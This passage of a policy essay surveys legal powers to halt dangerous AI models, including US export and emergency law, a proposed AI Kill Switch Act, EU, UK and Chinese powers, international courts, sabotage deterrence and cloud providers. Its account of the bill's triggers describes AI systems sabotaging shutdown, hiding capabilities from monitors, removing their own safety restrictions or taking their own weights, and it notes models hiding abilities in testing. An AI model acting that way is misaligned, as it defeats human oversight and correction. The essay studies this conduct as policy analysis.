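The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, is an alternative to export law. It applies after the president declares a national emergency, and a declaration already exists for foreign threats to information and communications technology. The act covers dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. It suits a hosted model better than export law in one respect, because the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to certain cloud-based services.

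Harvard Law Review nevertheless considers this route even weaker. The existing declaration covers technology coming into the country and requires officials to determine which countries or persons are foreign adversaries, so it fits badly with a ban that includes Canadians. The Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Congress has also barred the president from using these powers against "informational materials", which include publications and similar content. That protection might cover an AI model's answers, as Legion argued in its complaint.

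Export law's interim-controls provision, section 4817, contains a version of the bar on informational materials, although the essay treats that bar as a limit export law lacks. Under section 4817, Commerce may not control technology described in the part of the emergency-powers act that contains the bar. If a court decided that a model's answers are informational materials, the government would face the problem under both statutes, though the military-intelligence rule has no such clause. Emergency powers also depend on a foreign interest, so they are a poor tool against the hypothetical company in Texas.

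The government could instead ask a judge for an injunction. In an urgent case a federal court can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and anyone who defies it risks punishment for contempt. The main difficulty is that the government has to persuade the judge that the company is breaking the law or is about to, and no general federal statute forbids training or running a dangerous model. An injunction is therefore more useful for enforcing an existing order than for imposing a halt without one.

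Anthropic complied with the June letter. If it had ignored the letter, Commerce could have sued or issued a temporary denial order, which the export act provides for preventing imminent violations. Suing would have been risky for the department because Anthropic could have argued that remote access is not an export.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, who signed the June 18 letter to Lutnick, has proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would create a power specifically to compel a halt. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on the bill in late July, after the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. The draft text is short, and its effect depends mostly on its definitions.

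The bill applies to a company that operates a covered AI system, or a product containing one, and offers that technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in total from the technology in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The bill exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

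These conditions cover the largest commercial services but not most others who might have a copy of a model. A company that only publishes weights for download might not be covered, since it hosts nothing. A small firm running a model in its own office would not be covered either. Under the revenue condition, if "such technology" means a particular model, a developer's newest product would always fall outside the bill in its first calendar year. Fable, for example, came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. Lieu presumably meant all of a company's covered AI systems together. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could clarify this then.

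Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider milder measures when writing the rules, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Training is not on the list. The Secretary could order "action proportionate" to an incident, and the listed steps are only examples, so a lawyer could argue that an order might pause a training run. But the bill would not require companies to prepare for such an order.

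#### The trigger

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident "has occurred". The draft recognizes four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
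- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorized access to its own weights.

None of these can be used on suspicion alone, which is a serious limit because officials who want an interim halt will usually be acting on suspicion. The emergency power requires an actual incident. The drafters did consider risks that have not yet materialized, and they meant the milder measures for a "credible risk" of an incident, but that phrase concerns the abilities that companies would have to maintain.

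The bill would not have authorized the June order, because Fable had done what its users asked in the jailbreak and nobody had reported ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The most common reason for an urgent halt may well be a dangerous capability combined with a known weakness in the safeguards, and the bill has no trigger for that.

All four kinds of incident also have to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion is sensible up to a point, because companies would have a reason to test less if alarming results could lead to a shutdown. However, developers are most likely to catch a model hiding its abilities during tests. A model that repeatedly sabotaged its own shutdown in the laboratory would not trigger the power until it did so in use.

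A model that breaks out of a test is a harder case, and one that officials would not want to argue over during an emergency. The bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, so the Secretary could argue that the testing ended when the control failed. The developer could answer that the episode began as structured testing, a term the bill doesn't define.

The department might also learn of an incident late, because companies would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. That is slow compared with OpenAI's internal 30-minute rule.

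#### After the order

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the weights and the system's records, notify its users where practicable, and confirm compliance to the Secretary. The department would then verify compliance, by inspection if necessary, and the Secretary would report to Congress on the incident and the order. Preserving the weights and records keeps the evidence available to investigators.

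The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not respond within five days of the request, it would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill does not specify whether the court could suspend the order while considering the case, though appeals courts ordinarily have that power.

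The AI Kill Switch Act offers a much clearer path to a judge than Anthropic had in June, but it sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. An automatic expiry date would be easy to add and would make officials justify an extension.

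#### What refusal would cost

A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million for each day of the violation. For other breaches of the bill the maximum is $2 million a day. The larger number sounds severe, but OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web (November 2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The quarter has 92 days:

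$10 billion ÷ 92 days ≈ $109 million a day

$20 million ÷ $109 million ≈ 18 percent

The maximum fine is less than a fifth of OpenAI's average daily revenue. If the order affected a product that brought in more than $20 million a day, the company could take in more by ignoring the order than it would owe in fines.

This somewhat overstates the temptation to defy an order. An order would probably stop one model, not everything OpenAI sells, and customers might switch to its other models. OpenAI would also save the money it spends running the halted model. A company that openly defied the Department of Homeland Security during an AI emergency would have worse problems than the fine, including with investors and customers.

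The fine would also be slow, because the Secretary could impose it only after reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Each day of refusal would increase the fine, but the model could keep running during the hearing. A faster provision lets the Secretary refer an actual or imminent violation to the Attorney General, who could sue in a district court. The government could then ask a judge to enforce a specific statutory duty, which it cannot do today.

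Export law has harsher penalties than the proposed Kill Switch Act. A civil fine for an export violation can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a person who willfully violates the law can go to prison for up to 20 years. The Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalties. If Congress passed it as drafted, officials would have firmer legal authority for a shutdown but weaker penalties to enforce it.

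#### The switch as a target

A mandated shutdown capability could attract attackers. Someone who stole the right credentials could take a widely used model offline during a crisis, when hospitals or security teams were relying on it. Foreign intelligence services and extortionists would both have an interest in doing that.

The bill reduces this danger by leaving the controls with the company, so attackers could not disable several companies' models by breaking into one government system. Developers already have most of these controls. An attacker could still forge an order or bribe an employee. Companies would need a way to authenticate orders quickly, and the draft doesn't provide one. The department would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether dependent services could move to a backup.

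### The broader bills

Three newer proposals would create a permanent regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on December 4, 2026, when none had become law. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could still adopt its own power to halt a model.

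Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would impose the strictest control before release, because developers would need approval to release an advanced model. The agency would therefore have less need for an emergency order at launch, but it would still need one for a fault that appeared later, as the Fable jailbreak did.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a problem without waiting for a tip from a competitor or supplier. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This comes closer to a power over training than the Kill Switch Act does, and export law includes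 no such power.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, who had both signed the June letter to Lutnick. The original would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. It is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards, but it includes the power to block a dangerous model.

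A permanent regulator would take time to build. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after enactment. Even if Congress passed it in early 2027, officials facing an emergency before the second half of 2028 would probably still rely on export letters and companies' willingness to obey them.

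## Other countries' powers, and orders that must cross a border

The European Union has a statute under which officials can take an advanced AI model off the market, which Congress has yet to pass. Britain debated a shutdown power and rejected it, while China can suspend services inside its own borders. These powers are weaker when the developer or the servers are abroad.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

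The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, which can do a wide range of tasks. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

"Request" sounds mild, but under Article 101 a provider that refuses can be liable for a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. Suppose a company earned $40 billion in a year, which is OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 multiplied by four:

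3 percent × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

A company would have to defy the proposed US Kill Switch Act for 60 days to owe as much as the European fine. But that fine does not grow with each day of refusal, and the Commission must hear the company before imposing it. The EU AI Act also gives the Commission no technical means of its own to switch the model off.

Withdrawal means preventing further supply, and recall includes disabling a product customers already have. The provider of a hosted model could do both by closing the service to European customers. Neither measure is suited to stopping a training run, because both concern the market and the Act largely exempts research and development before release.

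The Commission could, in principle, move quickly. It can order risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but Article 93 attaches no such condition to withdrawal, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. The harsher measure oddly has the looser test, though a court would probably expect solid evidence anyway. *Article 93* also allows the Commission's AI Office to hold a structured dialogue first, in which the provider can offer commitments, but doesn't require it.

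The Act also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general product-safety enforcement rules (Springlex, 2024). Those rules normally allow a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In an urgent case, the authority can act first, then hear the company and promptly review the measure. This exception is the closest the Act comes to an interim halt of a general-purpose model.

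Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). National authorities do most of the other enforcement, but one that wants a general-purpose model halted has to ask the Commission.

National authorities have their own power over AI systems, the products that companies build with models. Article 79 lets them take "provisional measures" to ban or restrict a system on their national market, but only late in the process. The authority must first evaluate the system, find that it breaks the rules, and give the operator up to 15 working days to fix it. It can impose the measures only if the operator fails to do so. They are provisional because other countries and the Commission can still object to them.

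The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, a month after the US lifted its order against Anthropic. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not used them to withdraw a model. The main later amendments, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 as the Digital Omnibus package, mostly delay other parts of the Act and give the AI Office more products to supervise. They do not change the measures in Article 93.

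European officials have used privacy law to halt a chatbot. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI, an American company, to stop processing Italians' personal data while it investigated ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy almost immediately and restored it on April 28, after making changes. The interim halt worked because OpenAI chose to comply and could identify most Italian users by their location.

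### Britain's shutdown clause

In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends security duties to data centers. The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal and won the support of more than ten MPs from several parties, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

The clause, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would have allowed regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of a data center or an AI system running there. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped cause a compromise of important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. A minister could therefore act before anyone had proved AI's role. But the minister would have to believe that a compromise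 already existed, so a newly discovered jailbreak like Fable's would probably not qualify.

Sobel's clause prepares for a shutdown better than the US Kill Switch Act does. Data-center operators would have to install whatever equipment a shutdown requires, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. The secure channel would make orders much harder to forge. Operators could reopen only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials closed a site or turned off its systems by force, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation.

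However, the clause makes it an offence to neglect the preparations but not, expressly, to disobey a shutdown direction, so the regulations would have to deal with that. Small sites might also fall outside the bill, which covers data centers with a computing load of at least 1 megawatt, according to DAC Beachcroft, another law firm. A recent eight-chip server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a site just under the threshold could hold nearly a hundred, enough for dozens of copies of a large model.

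The bill went to the House of Lords without the clause. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers there and called them a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government rejected the idea in September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse the same models elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, quoting the BBC). The government also declined to back a separate bill from Sobel to ban superintelligence, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was exploring narrower measures.

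The Cabinet Office was right that a British order can't stop development abroad, but that is a weaker argument against a power over British data centers. If a system in a London data center were damaging hospital networks, shutting it down would help those hospitals even if the same model kept running in Virginia.

The government has since proposed a different power, aimed at the organizations that use a risky product. Under the "vendor-related directions" proposed in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), a minister could order an electricity company, for example, to stop using or disable a product that threatened national security, even if the supplier was foreign. The minister would normally consult both companies first, but could skip this for national security reasons.

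Regulations would have to specify in advance which organizations a minister can direct, and both Houses of Parliament would normally have to approve them. In an urgent case the minister could make the regulations immediately, but they would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. The 28-day limit would not apply to the direction itself, and anything already done under the regulations would remain valid.

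In October the government tabled another clause, on AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it could reach developers anywhere in the world, because the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company uses its model. The government could then inspect the developer, require tests and penalize refusal. Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and already gets some of them late. That dependence limits any British halt in practice, since British users would be the first to lose the model.

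MPs were still voting on the Lords' changes on November 24 (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)*, 2026). Britain's operational plans are also unfinished. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament on October 12 that the government was taking "the first steps" toward a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

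### China's power to suspend a service

China's main rules for chatbots and similar services are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. If a provider breaks them, regulators can punish it under existing cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can warn the provider or order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

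Formally, a suspension requires a violation. In practice a violation is easy to establish, because the rules forbid broad categories of content, including anything that endangers national security. Providers must also stop generating illegal content themselves when they discover it. Services that could influence public opinion must register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment, so the regulator already knows which providers to contact.

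The provider's own engineers would carry out the order. If they refused, the authorities could turn to app stores, cloud companies and the big internet carriers, which are state-owned. With the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, the Cybersecurity Law also lets officials temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area after a major security incident. That could isolate a data center, but it could also cut off everyone nearby.

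The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude models that a company develops or uses internally, so they would be a poor basis for stopping a training run. The Chinese state does, however, have many informal ways to make a company pause one. When a foreign service breaks Chinese law, the rules require the regulator to have other institutions take technical measures, which in practice means blocking access from inside China.

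### One order, three countries

Suppose country A discovers that criminals abroad are using a hosted model to attack its hospitals, and it orders an immediate halt. The developer is in country B, and the weights are on rented servers in country C. A's order binds people and property in A, but the developer's engineers and the servers are elsewhere.

A can begin by ordering its internet carriers to block the service and app stores to remove the app. This would stop most ordinary users in A within hours or days, but it would miss companies whose software supplier calls the model from a server abroad, because their traffic goes to the supplier. A could order its hospitals, banks and utilities to stop using products built on the model, as Britain's vendor-related directions would allow. Inspectors can check compliance because these organizations have staff and property in A.

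None of this stops the criminals, who reach the model from outside A. In this case the Cabinet Office's objection is correct. If the danger had been A's hospitals relying on a model that gave bad medical advice, A could have handled most of it alone.

Aviation regulators have an easier job than AI regulators. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on March 11 and European regulators grounded it on March 12, a day before the United States. They didn't need Boeing's consent, since a plane has to enter a country's airspace to fly there. A hosted AI model can cause harm in a country while its weights stay abroad.

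A can also put pressure on the developer. If the developer has a subsidiary in A, the government can fine it and seize its local assets. If it has no subsidiary there, the fine may go unpaid, because courts in B ordinarily won't collect another government's penalties. Italy faced this problem in January 2025, when it ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing data. DeepSeek had said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

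If A makes chips or chipmaking equipment, it can stop exporting them to B and C, much as the United States restricts sales to China. The chips already in C's data centers would keep working. An export ban might change B's behavior over months, but it would not help the hospitals that night.

To stop the model everywhere, A needs help from other countries and should usually ask B first. The developer can remotely remove the model from its servers in C, so B can stop it there by ordering the developer to act, even though B's police could not reach those machines. B still needs a law that allows such an order. If B were the United States, its export controls would suit A's request better than they suit a domestic halt, because the attackers are foreign users. The government would still have to show that remote use counts as an export.

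If B refuses, or the developer can't or won't act, C's authorities could order the cloud provider or data-center operator to disconnect the servers. They would need their own legal grounds, since A's order has no force in C. Countries usually request such help through mutual legal assistance, which was designed mainly for collecting criminal evidence and often takes months. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime has a faster, 24-hour network of contact points. They can help preserve data, but the convention doesn't give them a general power to shut down servers.

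Even if C acts, an uncooperative developer could load the same weights onto servers in a fourth country. An order in C is therefore most useful when the developer has no spare capacity elsewhere, or when C needs to cut off a particular site that is doing damage.

Governments could agree in advance to honor each other's halt requests for a short period, say 72 hours, while they examined the evidence. Each would name an office that could authenticate requests and had contacts at the local companies. A rival could use false alarms to disrupt successful companies, so the agreement would need to limit repeat requests and perhaps provide compensation for mistaken ones. It would still not cover any country that refused to join.

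### What an international court can order

A could instead sue B or C at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. While a case is pending, the court can issue temporary instructions to protect the rights in dispute. These instructions, called provisional measures, are the closest thing in international law to an interim halt.

The court ruled in 2001 that these orders are legally binding, but the case also showed how little they can achieve. Germany applied to the court on March 2, 1999, when Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The next day, the court ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution until the court reached a final decision. Arizona executed LaGrand that same day. The court later found that the United States had violated the order.

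Other governments have a mixed record of obeying interim orders from the International Court of Justice. Pakistan did not execute Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian citizen convicted of spying, after the court told it to wait in May 2017. Iran did not release its American hostages after an order in December 1979, and Russia did not suspend its invasion of Ukraine after an order in March 2022. Pakistan gave up little by waiting, while Russia would have had to stop a war. A government that believed a halt would lose it a lead in AI might see its situation as closer to Russia's.

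The court also needs both states' consent to its jurisdiction, through a treaty or a general declaration. The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s, and China doesn't have one. Without a treaty on AI halts, A would have to frame its complaint as a dispute under some other agreement that B or C had signed.

Even a valid order would be addressed to a state, not to the company with the servers. The court has no police or engineers to send to a data center. A can complain to the UN Security Council, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a response. A new international AI agency would probably also depend on someone in B or C to carry out the halt. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can report that a country is enriching uranium, but they can't switch off its centrifuges.

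### Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way around the need for consent. They expect that if a state saw a rival nearing overwhelming AI superiority, it would sabotage the rival's project, starting with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme, bombing data centers. If every government expected this, each would have a reason to hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already roughly describes relations between the major powers. To make it more stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centers away from cities and work toward inspections.

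The proposal's one advantage over a court order is that it doesn't require the target's cooperation. It is also more plausible against the few sites that can train a frontier model than against the many that can run one.

The threat works only if governments can tell when a rival has gone too far. A missile launch is visible, but a satellite image of a data center shows only the building and its cooling equipment, not what the chips are computing. A better algorithm could produce a large advance with no visible change at the site. A government might therefore attack an ordinary training run, or act only after a dangerous one had finished.

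Sabotage may also delay a developer only briefly, because the developer can keep copies of the weights elsewhere and resume on other machines. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later expanded its program. After an attack, a government would have strong reason to disperse and conceal its data centers, which would make a later halt harder to enforce. If the target had nuclear weapons, the attack could also start a far worse conflict than the one it was meant to prevent.

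Sabotage is poorly suited to enforcing an interim halt, which should be easy to reverse if the alarm turns out to be false. Anthropic restored Fable within a day of the June order's end, but nobody could restore a bombed data center that quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly answer that they hope no one will have to carry out the threat, and that frightened governments may resort to sabotage whether or not anyone endorses it. These are good reasons to discuss the danger openly and set up inspections, but weak reasons to use sabotage to enforce an interim halt.

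## Cloud providers

If a developer refuses to switch off its own model, the company that owns the machines can often do it instead. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

A cloud provider can rent chips to a developer that decides what to run on them, and it can also offer the developer's finished model to its own customers. Amazon does both for Anthropic. In a halt, a provider can withdraw a single model that it offers to customers, but it usually can't do the same for a model running on chips it rents out.

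### The landlord

Cloud providers know a lot about their customers but very little about the work those customers do on their machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six providers, found that they already collect customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and IP addresses. Providers also record which chips a customer has, how long it uses them, how much power the machines draw and how much data passes between them. Customers can hardly fake the number of chips they are billed for, though they can fake some of their personal details.

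Providers normally can't inspect a customer's code, data or weights, because they design their services to keep that material private. A provider might therefore know that a customer has kept 20,000 chips busy for a month, but not what model the customer is training.

Providers can infer some of what their customers are running. In 2024, a large training run had a recognizable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips worked at a fairly constant rate, with regular exchanges between machines and little traffic to the outside internet. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that used such technical records to tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers had mostly tested such tools on jobs they ran themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Reinforcement learning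 has probably made classification harder since 2024, because most of the chips in that kind of training run are doing inference.

A provider can be more confident about quantity. Suppose a customer rents 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, and Heim and colleagues assume in a similar example that a training run achieves 34 percent of the maximum:

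40,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 34 percent × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations

The result is a rough upper limit on the size of any single training run the customer could have completed. It is also the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a run, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A fixed threshold like this becomes less useful as developers learn to train strong models with less computing power.

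A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account, stop the machines, reduce the customer's computing capacity or refuse to supply more. Providers routinely cut off accounts, and Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible. But they consider it impossible for a provider to single out one model without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider ordered to stop only Fable 5 would therefore have needed Anthropic's help.

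A cloud provider can also lock a customer out of its stored files without deleting them. This suits an interim halt well because the model weights stay in place while investigators work.

### The shop

A cloud provider that sells access to AI models knows which customers use each model, and how much, because it bills them for that use. It can remove a model from its catalog or refuse it to particular customers, and leave everything else running.

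A developer may not be able to halt its model on a cloud company's machines itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may lack operational control over them. Depending on how Epoch AI counts those machines, its estimates of developers' computing power could change by around 10 to 25 percent. A halt that missed the cloud companies could therefore leave a lot of inference running. An order to the developer alone relies on the cloud companies to cooperate. Restarting can also take an extra step, as with Fable 5, which Anthropic restored on its own service first.

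The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would probably cover a large shop, but not a landlord that only rents out chips.

### The argument for using providers as intermediaries

Governments already require banks to confirm customers' identities and block suspicious payments, and require airlines to refuse boarding to certain passengers. Heim and colleagues proposed a similar role for cloud providers in AI. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what large customers told regulators, and cut off customers that broke the rules.

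The best argument for enforcing a halt through cloud providers is that a regulator would have few companies to deal with, since only a few have enough chips for frontier training and each may serve several developers. The regulator could also ignore nearly all of a provider's customers, because hardly any rent computing on that scale. And a provider can adjust or withdraw access at any time, whereas a government that has allowed the export of a chip can't easily get it back.

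The proposal is more convincing as a way to stop a known customer than as a way to discover a dangerous one. A provider that can't see a model can't tell when the model has started to deceive its testers, so someone else has to find the problem before the provider can act on it.

Heim and colleagues also acknowledged that US officials lacked the necessary powers. In 2024 the government could restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious hacking through US cloud services. It had no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later, and its existing powers didn't cover risks from American developers. The paper called for formal rules on who may use large-scale computing, official channels between providers and regulators, and a clear division of responsibilities. The US government has since worked mainly on foreign customers.

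### Rules about foreign customers

In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* points out that the rule would also have let the government prohibit certain services to particular customers, which is the power closest to a halt. In 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online archive of AI policies, still listed the rule as proposed, and the department does not appear to have finalized it since. The proposal rested partly on the Biden order that Trump revoked.

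Congress has been working to close another gap in export law, which could stop a Chinese company from buying an advanced chip but not from renting one in another country. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses for remote access and penalize violations. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that it was still going through Congress at the end of July. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

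If the bill passed, BIS could presumably send a cloud provider an "is informed" letter about a particular foreign customer, and the provider would have to stop serving that customer until it got a license. That would be an interim halt on computing power, but it would not help against a domestic training run.

BIS has closed part of the gap with an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access.

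The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is far fewer than the 6,144 chips Reflection AI used to pre-train Beam, but far more than the eight needed to run a copy. The rule is therefore aimed at customers who might train a model and would miss many who only wanted to run one.

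It is also slow. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers that already provide this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would mainly threaten their supply of new chips.

The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, is weaker still. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). A report might alert officials to a problem, but someone would still need the power to stop it.

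### Microsoft cuts off a military unit

In two cases from 2025, Microsoft suspended a large customer that objected or had time to prepare. Neither case involved a dangerous AI model, but they give some idea of how a cut-off works in practice.

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft began a review, and on September 25, 50 days after the report, it announced that it had stopped the unit from using some of its services (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft blocks Israeli military's access to some cloud services*, 2025). The company made the decision itself, for breach of its terms of use.

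Microsoft seems to have learned of the problem from journalists rather than from its own monitoring. Its president, Brad Smith, then cited evidence about the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. A cloud provider can find such evidence in its own records once it knows where to look.

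The Israeli military unit had probably moved the intercepted calls before Microsoft cut off its access. It appears to have transferred them out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian's account in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. The cut-off was also narrow, since Microsoft continued to supply other products to Israel's defence ministry, as Amnesty International noted.

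A model's weights are much easier to move than a huge archive of phone calls. If a halt is meant to keep the weights in place, the provider should lock the account before anyone announces an investigation, and review the evidence afterwards. Microsoft announced an investigation and reviewed the evidence before it acted against the account, which was fair to the customer but useless for containment.

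### Microsoft cuts off an oil refiner

The Russian company Rosneft owns 49 percent of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft soon suspended its services to the company. Employees lost access to Outlook and Teams, and Nayara turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, for temporary communications, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

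Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft was denying it access to its own data and to products it had fully paid for (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). The court issued a notice to Microsoft on July 28. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to the export-control trade publication WorldECR (2025). Nayara then withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*), so the court never decided whether the suspension had breached the contract.

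Microsoft cut off Nayara within ten days of the sanctions, much sooner than it acted against the Israeli unit. A legal measure that names the customer evidently speeds up the decision. But an American provider was applying a European measure to an Indian customer, and the suspension ended once the case reached an Indian court. A provider that carries out one country's AI halt against a customer in another country could face the same kind of lawsuit. Officials who want the halt to last even two weeks would need the support of the customer's government.

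### How many companies an order would name

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022.

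Epoch AI has also estimated how much the leading developers use. It converts different chips into the equivalent number of H100s:

| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Who owns most of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google, its parent company |
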